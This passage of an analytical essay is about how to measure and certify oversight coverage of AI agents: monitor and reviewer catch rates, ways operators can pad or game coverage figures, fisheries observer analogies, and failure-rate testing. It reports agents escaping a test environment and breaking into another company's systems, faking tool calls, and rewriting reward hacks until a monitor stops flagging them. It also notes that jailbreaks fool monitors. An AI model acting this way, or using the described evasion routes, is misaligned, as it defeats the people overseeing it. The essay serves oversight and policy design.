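| The filter keeps the flag | 90% | 180 |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 70% | 126 |

Effective coverage is about 12.6%, so an operator could truthfully advertise 99.9% recording coverage while its reviewers caught about one harmful action in eight. Recording every action would raise effective coverage by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Monitoring every recorded action would raise it to 50.3%, and almost all the remaining losses would come from flagging, filtering and review.

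This reduces the illustrative 25% monitoring rate for changes to an effective coverage of 12.6%. The invented firm's agent would then have to make 23 bad changes, not 11, before the firm had a 95% chance of catching one. To get back to 11, the firm would have to monitor about half its changes, which would also double its false alarms.

### Why average rates mislead

The rates in the formula are for harmful actions, but operators usually know only the rates for all actions. Suppose the firm monitors 25% of its changes overall, but the harmful ones all come through a rarely used tool that it samples at 0.2%. Effective coverage is then 0.1%, although the overall rate would give 12.6%. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a real example, since they all occurred on traffic sampled at 0.2%.

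Multiplying rates from separate tests can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious and half are well disguised. The monitor and the reviewer both catch every obvious action, but the monitor flags only 60% of the disguised ones, and the reviewer recognises only 40% of the disguised ones it flags. Tested separately on all harmful actions, the monitor would average 80% and the reviewer 70%, which multiply to 56%. Together they actually catch 62%, because obvious actions make up a larger share of what the monitor flags, and the reviewer recognises 77.5% of those flagged actions. If an agent disguises all its harmful actions, they catch 24%.

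Repetition doesn't always make a bad action more likely to be caught either. An 80% flagging rate could mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of flagging any bad action, or that it always flags four kinds and never flags a fifth. In the second case, an agent could repeat the fifth kind a thousand times without being flagged.

### What monitors miss

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues describe failures at several stages. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because environments had reset or runs had ended early. Agents had also learned to fake tool calls, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1%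 of its traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

A flagging rate of 80% is realistic for attacks that a developer writes itself. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%, and METR found that the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could read the agent's reasoning. But METR found that basic jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors even when the monitors had been warned about the attack.

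Anthropic's tests of a monitor used during training showed the same weakness. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks, in which a model earns its training reward without properly doing the task. Anthropic then let a model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the threshold for concern. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard, but a single catch rate still means little unless the developer says how hard the attacker tried to avoid detection.

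Models can also be poor judges when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) tested AI systems on questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems. A model judge that assessed each answer in a single call approved 38% to 94% of the incorrect answers. If such a judge also approved every correct answer, it would approve 81% to 98% of the answers from a system that was right 70% of the time.

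Asking the same judge again would not remove its bias. Mouzouni separates bias from random noise, which averages out over repeated calls. A judge that consistently favours long answers, for example, will favour them on the tenth call too. Measuring the bias requires cases with known answers.

The range of 38% to 94% is a good reason not to accept a model's approval as evidence until someone has tested that model on known errors. It is not an estimate of what current agent monitors miss, because it comes from single answers by models such as GPT-4.1, which is now old, and a monitor looking for misconduct in an agent's transcript has a different task.

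### Flags that nobody reads

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and its researchers read about 50 of them, according to the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one transcript in a million. The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

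Reading so few flags could be reasonable if nearly all the rest are false alarms, but the filter must be extremely accurate. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 flags are real. To send people only 50 cases and still include nine of those 10, the filter can pass no more than 41 of the 99,990 false flags. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates its filters without checking how many real cases they now discard.

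Reviewers' time also limits how many mistakes are caught. If reviewers receive F flags in a month and can examine only R, they examine at most R ÷ F of the flags. If the invented firm's staff could examine only half the flags, and couldn't tell which were most urgent, effective coverage would fall from 12.6% to 6.3%, while monitoring coverage would stay at 25%.

Flags may also arrive all at once. One failure Reid and colleagues examine is "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene." In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident produces 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 a week. They acknowledge that a company could clear flags faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough.

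### What reviewers miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of the 36 participants was given six short Python tasks, and the agent wrote one function in each. Two of the six functions were correct, two had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two had an error that the tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

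The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze and heart activity, and after each task asked them how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. The table shows how far they got toward fixing the errors.

| What the participant did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
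| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two errors by less targeted means. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total members' charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this error, but testing a cancelled charge would not have.

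Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish caught errors from missed ones, so a certifier probably can't verify attention with sensors.

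If the reviewer recognises 39% of errors instead of 70%, effective coverage in the example falls to 7.1%. That may be too low for flagged cases, since the reviewer already knows that something may be wrong. The study's conditions are closer to routine approval, where most of the work is correct and the errors aren't marked. Suppose 10 of the firm's 2,000 monthly payments are wrong and a clerk approves every payment. Review coverage is 100%, but at a 39% detection rate about six of the wrong payments go through.

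Thirty seconds per payment may also be too little. If each payment needed 10.8 minutes, reviewing all 2,000 would take 360 hours a month instead of 17. Most payments are simpler to check than code, but the firm should measure how long its reviewers need before deciding how many to employ.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They cite research on automation bias and on approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Agents also produce more material than anyone can properly read.

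This is a position paper that draws on others' studies, many about other kinds of automation, so we can't tell from it how quickly a payments clerk's skill would decline. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with AI agents and their success at fixing errors, although a single session can't reveal a slow loss of skill. Python experience did matter, with beginners fixing 17% of silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

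Feedback may help people catch mistakes. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain some of the increase. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to notice fatigue. They also suggest building pauses into the software so that people think before they approve an action.

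### How quickly someone responds

Recognising a harmful action helps only if the reviewer can still do something about it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as depending on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. In that time, the invented firm's agent would take about 6,900 actions, including seven payments. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, during which the firm's agent would make about 467 payments. Either delay could be too long to recover a payment.

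### What GovAI wants developers to report

GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic from what they publish. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of a misbehaving agent. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how many are then passed on by later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees had independently flagged, which isn't very informative if employees notice only obvious cases.

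GovAI recommends that developers:

- report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
- report the time between an attack and its detection
- make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

Multiplying the three shares gives effective coverage for actions that reach the log. In the example, the shares would be 25%, 72% (80% × 90%) and 70%, which gives 12.6%. A certifier would also need recording coverage from an independent record and the number of flags waiting for review.

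### Planted errors

Real errors are too rare to be an efficient test of reviewers. If one payment in 200 is wrong, an expert would have to recheck about 10,000 payments, or five months' worth, to find 50 errors. A certifier can instead plant 50 errors, such as invoices with the bank details changed to those of an account the certifier controls.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the activity of a developer's AI agents and measuring the share that gets past both monitors and reviewers. The United States already uses similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration inserts fake images of weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Apollo Research has used planted failures to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of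 no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

A certifier can measure effective coverage directly by planting errors at the start of the pipeline, instead of multiplying rates from separate tests. If it plants 200 harmful changes and the firm's reviewers catch 25, effective coverage for that kind of change is 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 18%. Tracing the other 175 shows where in the pipeline each was missed. The certifier can also test the reviewers alone, for example by giving them 50 planted errors and passing them if they miss no more than nine. A team that recognises less than 70% of errors would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

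The main objection to testing with planted errors is that they may be easier to catch than real ones. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. The difficulty of a planted error is also hard to judge in advance. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote all six of their silent errors themselves, and participants fixed one in 75% of cases and another in 8%. This difference had not appeared in the pilot. An operator could therefore get almost any result it wanted by choosing which errors to plant.

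The timing of planted errors may matter too. When a silent error came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When they had completed a correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that catching one planted error could make reviewers briefly more alert to the next. Planting fifty errors in one morning would therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers normally catch.

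The certifier should therefore write the planted errors itself, base them on real incidents, spread them over several months and report the result for each type. It can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of, so a good result is best read as an upper limit on real detection. If the reviewers do badly, that is strong evidence that they would miss harder errors too.

### What else a certificate should require

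The certifier should set a minimum for effective coverage in each stratum, based on how much harm it will tolerate. If 10 payments a month are wrong and the certifier will accept one getting through, the firm has to stop 90% of them. A clerk who recognises 39% falls far short. Two such clerks would stop 63% between them if they missed errors independently, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. To reach 90% with one clerk, the firm would need an automatic check that stopped about five in six of the errors the clerk missed.

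Reviewers need a deadline and a limit on the queue. For example, if any flagged change waits longer than one working day, the agent could be limited to proposing changes until the reviewers catch up. A surge of flags would then slow the agent down instead of letting it carry on unsupervised. The reviewers also need the authority and the technical means to stop the agent themselves.

The firm should repeat the planted-error test whenever it changes the monitor, the filter or the review process. A filter update that halves the number of flags might remove only false alarms, or it might remove half the real cases, and the coverage figures would be the same either way.

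## How can an operator meet a coverage target without better oversight?

An operator can raise its coverage figure without improving anyone's chance of catching a harmful action. It can change what counts as an action, add harmless actions, store less in each record, move risky work to systems that nobody counts, or approve actions without reading them.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart’s Law*, by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes Strathern's better-known 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

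### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of the law.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, an operator can meet the target by luck, without any bad behaviour. A measure usually equals the goal plus some noise, so a high score partly reflects luck. Suppose a certifier cares about long-run coverage but sees only one month of data, and luck with outages causes as much of the variation between operators as real differences do. If both are normally distributed, an operator that scores 0.4 percentage points above average is probably only about 0.2 points above average in the long run. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to overcome, since the certifier can discount high scores in advance.

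In the extremal variant, pressure pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose 10 of the invented firm's 2,000 monthly payments are wrong, and eight of those are among the 200 riskiest. A clerk who spends five minutes on each of the 200 might catch 70% of the eight errors, or 5.6 on average. If the certifier then demands 100% review coverage and the firm hires nobody, the clerk has 30 seconds per payment. At a catch rate of 20%, the clerk finds two errors on average, fewer than half as many as at 10% coverage.

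The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes a measure without changing whatever made it a good sign. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't improve learning. Firms with thorough logs might have fewer accidents because careful engineers are responsible for both. A careless firm that buys logging software to meet a threshold would still lack those engineers.

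The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the reward. An operator that creates harmless actions just to record them does much the same thing.

### Changing the total

The simplest way is to narrow the definition of a policy-relevant action. Suppose 8,000 of the firm's 98,000 monthly changes go through an old connector that loses 5% of its records, or 400 a month, and every other change has a complete record. Coverage of changes is 99.6%, which is below a 99.9% threshold. The firm then reclassifies the connector's changes as "synchronisation", a category it doesn't count as policy-relevant. Coverage rises to 100%, although the connector still loses 400 records a month.

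Operators sometimes have legitimate reasons to exclude actions, so the certifier should decide which actions count. It could count every tool call by default and exempt particular kinds on request. When the list of exemptions changes, the operator could report coverage under both lists for one period, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the new definition. However, the certifier knows less about the operator's systems than the operator does and must rely on the operator's description of each tool. Counting every call by default also makes it easier for the operator to pad the total.

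Padding works because coverage depends on the number of covered actions as well as the number of gaps. If U actions are uncovered out of N, and the operator adds k harmless actions with good records, then

coverage = 1 − U ÷ (N + k)

Suppose the firm has 2,000 unrecorded actions and adds 2,000,000 trivial ones, all recorded.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
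| Recorded actions | 1,998,000 | 3,998,000 |
| Recording coverage | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Unrecorded actions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of passing 2,995 random checks with no failures | 5% | 22% |

The same 2,000 actions remain unrecorded, but each is now half as likely to appear in a random sample. To reach 99.99%, the firm would need 18,000,000 extra actions a month, or about seven a second. A script that repeatedly checks whether a file exists could easily supply them. The firm could also split real work into smaller steps. For example, opening each invoice's header and body separately would add as many as 1,900,000 reads. A software update might cause this unintentionally.

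A minimum for each stratum stops extra reads from hiding missing payments. If none of the firm's 2,000 payments are recorded, coverage of payments is 0% however many reads the firm adds. But an operator can also pad within a stratum. If the firm paid every invoice in two instalments, it would make 4,000 payments, and a 99.9% threshold would allow four missing records instead of two. A fixed limit on the number of gaps would prevent this, but it would be stricter for a firm whose business really had doubled. The certifier can look for padding by comparing actions with an outside measure of work, such as the number of invoices. If reads per invoice double in a month, the firm should have to explain why.

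### Thin records and uncounted systems

A firm whose log storage is nearly full could stop saving the details of each action and keep only the tool's name and the time. Its recording coverage would not change, because an action counts as recorded if even one field is saved. Requiring audit-grade records makes this harder, but a field can be filled in and still be useless. If all 2,000 payment records list the approver as "finance team", a check for empty fields will pass them all, although an auditor cannot tell who approved any payment.

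The certifier can address this by counting undecidable records as failures. For each sampled payment, the auditor checks whether the record establishes that the payment met policy. If it doesn't, the payment counts as uncovered, even if every field is filled in. Payment coverage in this example would then be 0%. This rule is harsh on an operator whose record is undecidable because an outside service lost its own log. It also gives firms a reason to weaken their policies. An auditor can easily confirm compliance with "any employee may approve a payment", but that policy offers little protection.

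A firm could instead take the risky work out of the count. Suppose its agent stops making payments itself. Every evening it lists them in a spreadsheet, and an ordinary script sends the money overnight. The log now contains 30 file edits a month instead of 2,000 payments. The agent still decides who gets paid, but the payments stratum is empty, so its coverage is 100% under the convention Nian and colleagues use for empty totals.

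To discourage this, the certifier could make the firm publish a list of the systems its certificate does not cover, including any program that acts on an agent's output. A customer could then see that payments are outside the certificate. The list can include only systems the firm knows about and admits to. Anthropic, for example, discovered one employee's unlogged agents only after they had deleted other people's jobs. The certifier can check part of the list against outside evidence, for example by asking who or what initiated each payment on the bank statement. A detailed public list could also help an attacker find unwatched systems, so the certifier may need to keep some technical details confidential.

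### Approving without reading

Review coverage is the easiest kind to fake, because the software records the reviewer's click but not what the reviewer thought about. A clerk who spends two seconds on each of 2,000 payments finishes in just over an hour and achieves 100% review coverage, the same score as a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each.

A minimum time for each approval would not help much. Time spent was a useful sign of careful checking in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, but once it becomes a requirement, a clerk can leave each payment open on the screen and do something else.

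Unannounced random checks are better. The certifier could arrive on a random day, choose 20 payments that the clerk has just approved and ask what evidence supported each one. If the clerk skims on half of all days and a visit on such a day always reveals it, three visits have an 87.5% chance of finding the problem. Planted errors can supplement the visits. The main limitation is that news of a check can spread quickly through an office and make everyone more careful for a while.

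### What code coverage predicts

Software developers use a similar measure called code coverage, which is the share of a program that its tests run. Many developers treat it as a sign that the tests are good. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examined how well code coverage predicts whether a set of tests finds faults.

The researchers used five Java programs with about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random suites from the tests that the programs' developers had written. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, from 3 tests up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They then used a tool to create thousands of faulty versions of each program, each with one small change such as a deleted call, and measured what share of these faults each suite detected.

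They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the suites with more coverage always find more faults, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of the same size, it was generally low to moderate. It dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a program that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Much of the apparent value of coverage therefore came from the number of tests.

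For HSQLDB, a database program, test suites with more coverage caught a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran (τ = −0.35). Those suites included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it, much as a clerk could open every payment without checking any. The results were almost the same under three definitions of coverage, the strictest of which resembles the one that aviation requires for its most critical software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

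Other researchers disagreed about how to interpret such results. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) compare the study with another from 2014, which covered 250 Java projects. It found a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection, and adding the number of tests to its model did not improve the predictions. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should not hold the size of a suite fixed, because developers normally increase coverage by adding tests.

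They also tested 231 real faults. For each one, a program built suites by choosing developers' tests at random and keeping those that increased coverage. Suites with higher coverage were more likely to detect the fault, and were also larger.

I find the reply persuasive on the main point, that higher coverage is a good sign when it comes from more real testing. But the tests in both experiments came from developers' existing suites. Neither experiment studied tests written only to reach a target, which could run every line while checking nothing. The results therefore show how well coverage works as a measure under fairly honest conditions, but not how well it would work if certification depended on it.

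### Observers on fishing vessels

Fisheries have a closer equivalent to certification thresholds. Regulators require independent observers on a share of trips because captains, who report their own catches in logbooks, may leave things out.

The required share varies a lot. *CMM 2018-05 Annex C 06*, from the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific (WCPFC), sets a 5% minimum for longliners there. Longliners trail long lines of baited hooks, and purse seiners catch whole schools of fish in a large net. The table's other figures come from RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster; Global Tuna Alliance, a group of retailers and supply-chain companies; and ISSF, a tuna sustainability organisation.

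| Fishery | Observer coverage required or in place |
|---|---|
| Western and central Pacific longliners | 5% |
| Western and central Pacific purse seiners | 100% before the pandemic, zero in 2020, observers approved to return in January 2023 |
| Eastern Pacific large purse seiners | 100% |
| Eastern Pacific small purse seiners | Almost none |
| Eastern Pacific longliners | 5% |
| Atlantic large longliners | 10% |

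The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which certifies sustainable fisheries, also introduced a 30% threshold for independent observation by people or cameras on the high seas. According to MSC's *Fisheries Program Revisions*, critics objected that the threshold did not match widely adopted practice. The wider monitoring rules also kept many well-managed fisheries from certification, particularly those that catch fish by hand or with poles.

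MSC now proposes 20% coverage for a "best practice" score on the high seas, with exemptions for pole-and-line and similar fishing. The consultation closes on 8 December 2026. MSC chose 20% because a review found that regional fisheries bodies typically had that target, although the longline minimums in the table are 5% and 10%. The proposed requirement is a management policy with an objective of at least 20%, which is weaker than requiring 20% of fishing to have been observed. If an AI certifier made the same change, a firm could be certified for intending to meet the target without having met it.

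The Pacific longline rule illustrates the problem of letting operators choose how to count, because each member of the commission chooses its own unit. In its *Position Statement for TCC19* (2023), WWF lists four in use (days at sea, trips, days fished and hooks) and argues that each has different biases. WWF, which campaigns for stricter monitoring, wants everyone to use hooks. *Status of Observer Data Management* (Panizza, Vidal and colleagues, 2026) compares the coverage members reported with the coverage that the submitted data support.

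| Longline fleet | Coverage the member reported | Coverage in the submitted data |
|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu, 2024 | 6 of 48 trips (12.5%) | 5 of 118 trips (4.2%) |
| South Korea, 2024 | 3,609 of 47,036 days (7.7%) | 3,180 of 53,410 days (6.0%) |
| China, 2025 | 3,031 of 29,427 days (10.3%) | 919 of 29,427 days (3.1%) |
| Chinese Taipei, 2024 | 7,340 of 81,806 days (9.0%) | 8,441 of 81,806 days (10.3%) |

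Vanuatu's two figures differ mainly because they use different totals, and only the higher one meets the 5% minimum. China's differ because the database contains fewer than a third of the observed days China reported. The figures are provisional, the Chinese data exclude some fishing outside the commission's area, and Chinese Taipei reported less coverage than its data support, so none of this is evidence of cheating. But a certifier that accepted members' own figures would have passed all four fleets.

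An observer on board also does not guarantee a usable record. In 2025, purse seiners made an estimated 2,217 trips, and Panizza and colleagues could confirm an observer on 1,880 of them (85%). By July 2026 they had received data from 1,809 trips but had entered only 939 in the database, or 42% of all trips. Staff have a growing backlog, and the main funding for this work has never increased. An operator of AI agents could similarly collect far more records than its auditors could use.

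### How behaviour changes under observation

*Observing unobserved fishing characteristics in the drift gillnet fishery for swordfish* (2021), from the US National Marine Fisheries Service, describes an "observer effect", in which crews fish in different places, make shorter trips or avoid unwanted species more carefully when an observer is on board. Suppose a crew discards 10 unwanted fish on each observed trip and 30 on each unobserved one. If observers cover 5% of trips and the regulator assumes the rest are similar, it will estimate 10 discarded fish per trip when the true average is 29.

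There is some evidence that this happens. According to the *SSC Sub Panel Peer Review Report* (2019), an analysis of New England groundfish vessels found statistically significant differences between observed and unobserved trips on many measures, but not all. The analysis compared trips by the same vessels, so the differences can't be due to observers sailing with more careful crews. A related analysis found that crews sometimes had a financial incentive to discard fish, but could not estimate how much they discarded as a result.

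Self-reported records also seem least reliable for catches that captains have little reason to report. Morrell, Dettloff and colleagues compared captains' logbooks with observers' data in *Quantification of "observer effect" in the United States Atlantic pelagic longline fishery*. The two generally agreed for the species crews were trying to catch, but for low-value species and unwanted catch, the observers' data implied 1.4 to 5.4 times as many fish as the logbooks. If an agent's operator behaved similarly, its log could be accurate for ordinary invoices but poor for failed payments and policy breaches.

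Observing every fishing trip would remove the observer effect, since crews would have no unobserved trips on which to behave differently. But NMFS identifies a separate bias from vessels that never carry observers, whose trips may be unlike any in the data. High coverage of the other vessels cannot correct this bias. AI systems outside the certificate create the same problem, which is a good reason to publish a list of them next to the coverage figure.

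A certifier of AI agents has one advantage over a fisheries regulator. A fishing crew can see an observer come aboard, but an independent record of an agent's actions can run all the time. The certifier can then choose which days to examine after they have ended, when the firm can no longer change how it behaved.

### When an imperfect target still helps

Targets can still be useful under Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, selecting for a higher score still raises the expected value of the goal, although by less than the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how large the errors in the measure can be. With normally distributed errors, the law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, higher scores go with worse results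 among the top scorers. Padding could produce such errors, because an operator can add unlimited trivial actions. Among operators that report 99.999%, the best figures might belong mostly to those that pad the most.

Fisheries offer some evidence that even a poor target is better than none. Panizza and colleagues credit the 5% rule, which took effect in 2012, with bringing in observer data from longliners. Compliance has been patchy. Over ten years of evaluations, WCPFC gave members an average score of 64% for meeting the minimum. But scientists now have independent data on a fishery where they would otherwise depend more heavily on captains' logbooks.

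A coverage target is more likely to help with recording than with human review. A complete record of a payment is useful to an auditor even if the firm kept it only to meet the target. But reviewers have limited attention, so forcing a clerk to look at everything can make the clerk worse at finding the errors that matter. A firm with a review target therefore needs enough staff to review carefully.

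A low coverage figure is more trustworthy than a high one, because operators have little reason to make their coverage look worse. A certifier can use a threshold to reject deployments with poor coverage without rewarding operators for exceeding it. Ranking operators by coverage, or offering a better certificate for each extra nine (99%, 99.9% and so on), would give them the most reason to raise the figure in the range where it is least informative about oversight.

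## Should a certificate depend on a coverage number at all?

An operator can raise its coverage figure without overseeing its agent any better, so a certifier might prefer to rely on something else. None of the sources discussed so far makes the full case for a numeric condition. The following argument for one is a construction for comparison, although some authors hold parts of it:

- A certifier can check a coverage claim.
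- An operator can fail to meet it.
- Buyers can use it to compare deployments.
- Without records, nobody can verify most other claims about an agent.

### The premises and their objections

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails Zhao's test for an auditable claim because it doesn't specify a policy, a period, a set of records or a decision rule. A claim that 99.9% of March's payments have audit-grade records can specify all four.

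The main objection to making a certificate depend on a coverage number is that a figure like 99.9% is less precise than it looks, because it depends heavily on counting rules. SWE-agent's log was 91.0% complete if refused calls counted and at least 99.5% complete if they did not. Publishing the rules with the figure answers most of this objection, since two certifiers could then get the same result from the same records, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 99.9% rather than 99.8%.

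*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a retest can overturn a numerical certificate, while documents about a process contain no claim that a test could refute. However, the paper is defending limits on failure rates, and it criticises the use of oversight logs as a substitute for accountability for outcomes. Its argument therefore supports basing a certificate on a number, but not necessarily on oversight coverage.

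A small operator with a harmless agent might fail certification because checking is expensive. A firm a hundredth the size of the invented one would have 19,000 reads a month. Testing a 99.9% threshold for reads would take it about 2,640 checks, compared with 2,995 at the larger firm, so it would do 88% of the work for 1% of the reads. A 99% threshold would reduce this to about 300 checks at either firm. The small firm would still need an independent record, and it may have no second team to run a gateway.

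The weakest premise is that coverage can be used to compare deployments, because a fully recorded deployment can still do a lot of harm. Suppose firm A has complete records of its 2,000 payments, 40 of which are wrong. Firm B lacks records for four of its 2,000 payments, and two of the recorded ones are wrong. With a 99.9% coverage threshold, A would qualify for a certificate and B would not, even though B made at most six wrong payments.

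Protecting the records better would not change this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses storing cryptographic fingerprints of records on a blockchain. A matching fingerprint is evidence that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the recorded action was authorised or correct. Buyers can use coverage to compare how much evidence two firms keep, but they need another measure to compare how safe the firms' agents are.

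The premise about records is the strongest. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They add that better-behaved models would not change this, because failures also come from tools, outside services and human approvals. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email, but the authorization server's complete log contains no permission for it. An auditor without the server's log might have accepted the confirmation as approval.

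Nian and colleagues describe one partial substitute for records, a method that embeds a statistical signal in the text each agent writes so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote what. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers. It also can't show whether an action complied with policy.

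Records can also compromise privacy. A log of an agent's reads can expose customers, and the times of approvals show an employer how fast each clerk works. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system that encrypts the contents of each event by default and lets the operator disclose events one at a time. A certifier sampling 2,995 of the invented firm's 1,900,000 reads would see the contents of about one in 630. This protects customers from the auditor, but not from whoever holds the decryption keys. The system also does not aim to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, so the certifier would still need an independent count of events.

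Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and retention. Nian and colleagues likewise treat privacy as a constraint on how to design records, not a reason to do without them. Their position is convincing for payments, where an auditor needs a few business details, but less so for an agent that reads medical files, where even a file name can reveal a diagnosis.

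### Testing how often the agent is wrong

Levy and Perl propose certifying an AI system by its failure rate, in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variation the system must handle, ε. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which also reflects how many accidents society will accept. The developer then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

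Their example is a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many random variations of it within ε, such as added glare.
2. For each variation, record how much confidence the system gives to its highest-scoring wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transform them if they don't.
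4. Use the distribution to estimate how often a variation would cause a wrong classification.
5. Average the estimates over many images and add a margin for sampling error.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any independent scores between 0 and 1. For a margin t and a risk of error α, the number of images needed is

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

To certify a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the margin t can be at most 0.001, so the developer needs about 1.5 million images even if the estimated failure rate is zero. A pass-or-fail test with no failures needs 2,995 images. For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. If that target is treated as a rate per image, certifying it at the 99% confidence they suggest would take about 2.3 billion billion images. The same pass-or-fail test would take about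 4.6 billion images. They acknowledge that the margin is very conservative and present the example as a proof of concept, without certifying a real system.

The certificate also depends on assumptions about the inputs. Because the variations are random, the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, and it lapses if real inputs move outside ε. The scores must be normally distributed, and they often are not for language models when the variations are typing errors. In one exhaustive check of such errors, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

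The invented firm could use a simpler version. The certifier would set δ at 0.1%, let ε cover the usual range of invoice layouts and scan quality, and test the agent on 2,995 invoices for which the certifier knows the correct payments. An agent that made no mistakes would pass. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would still make two wrong payments a month on average.

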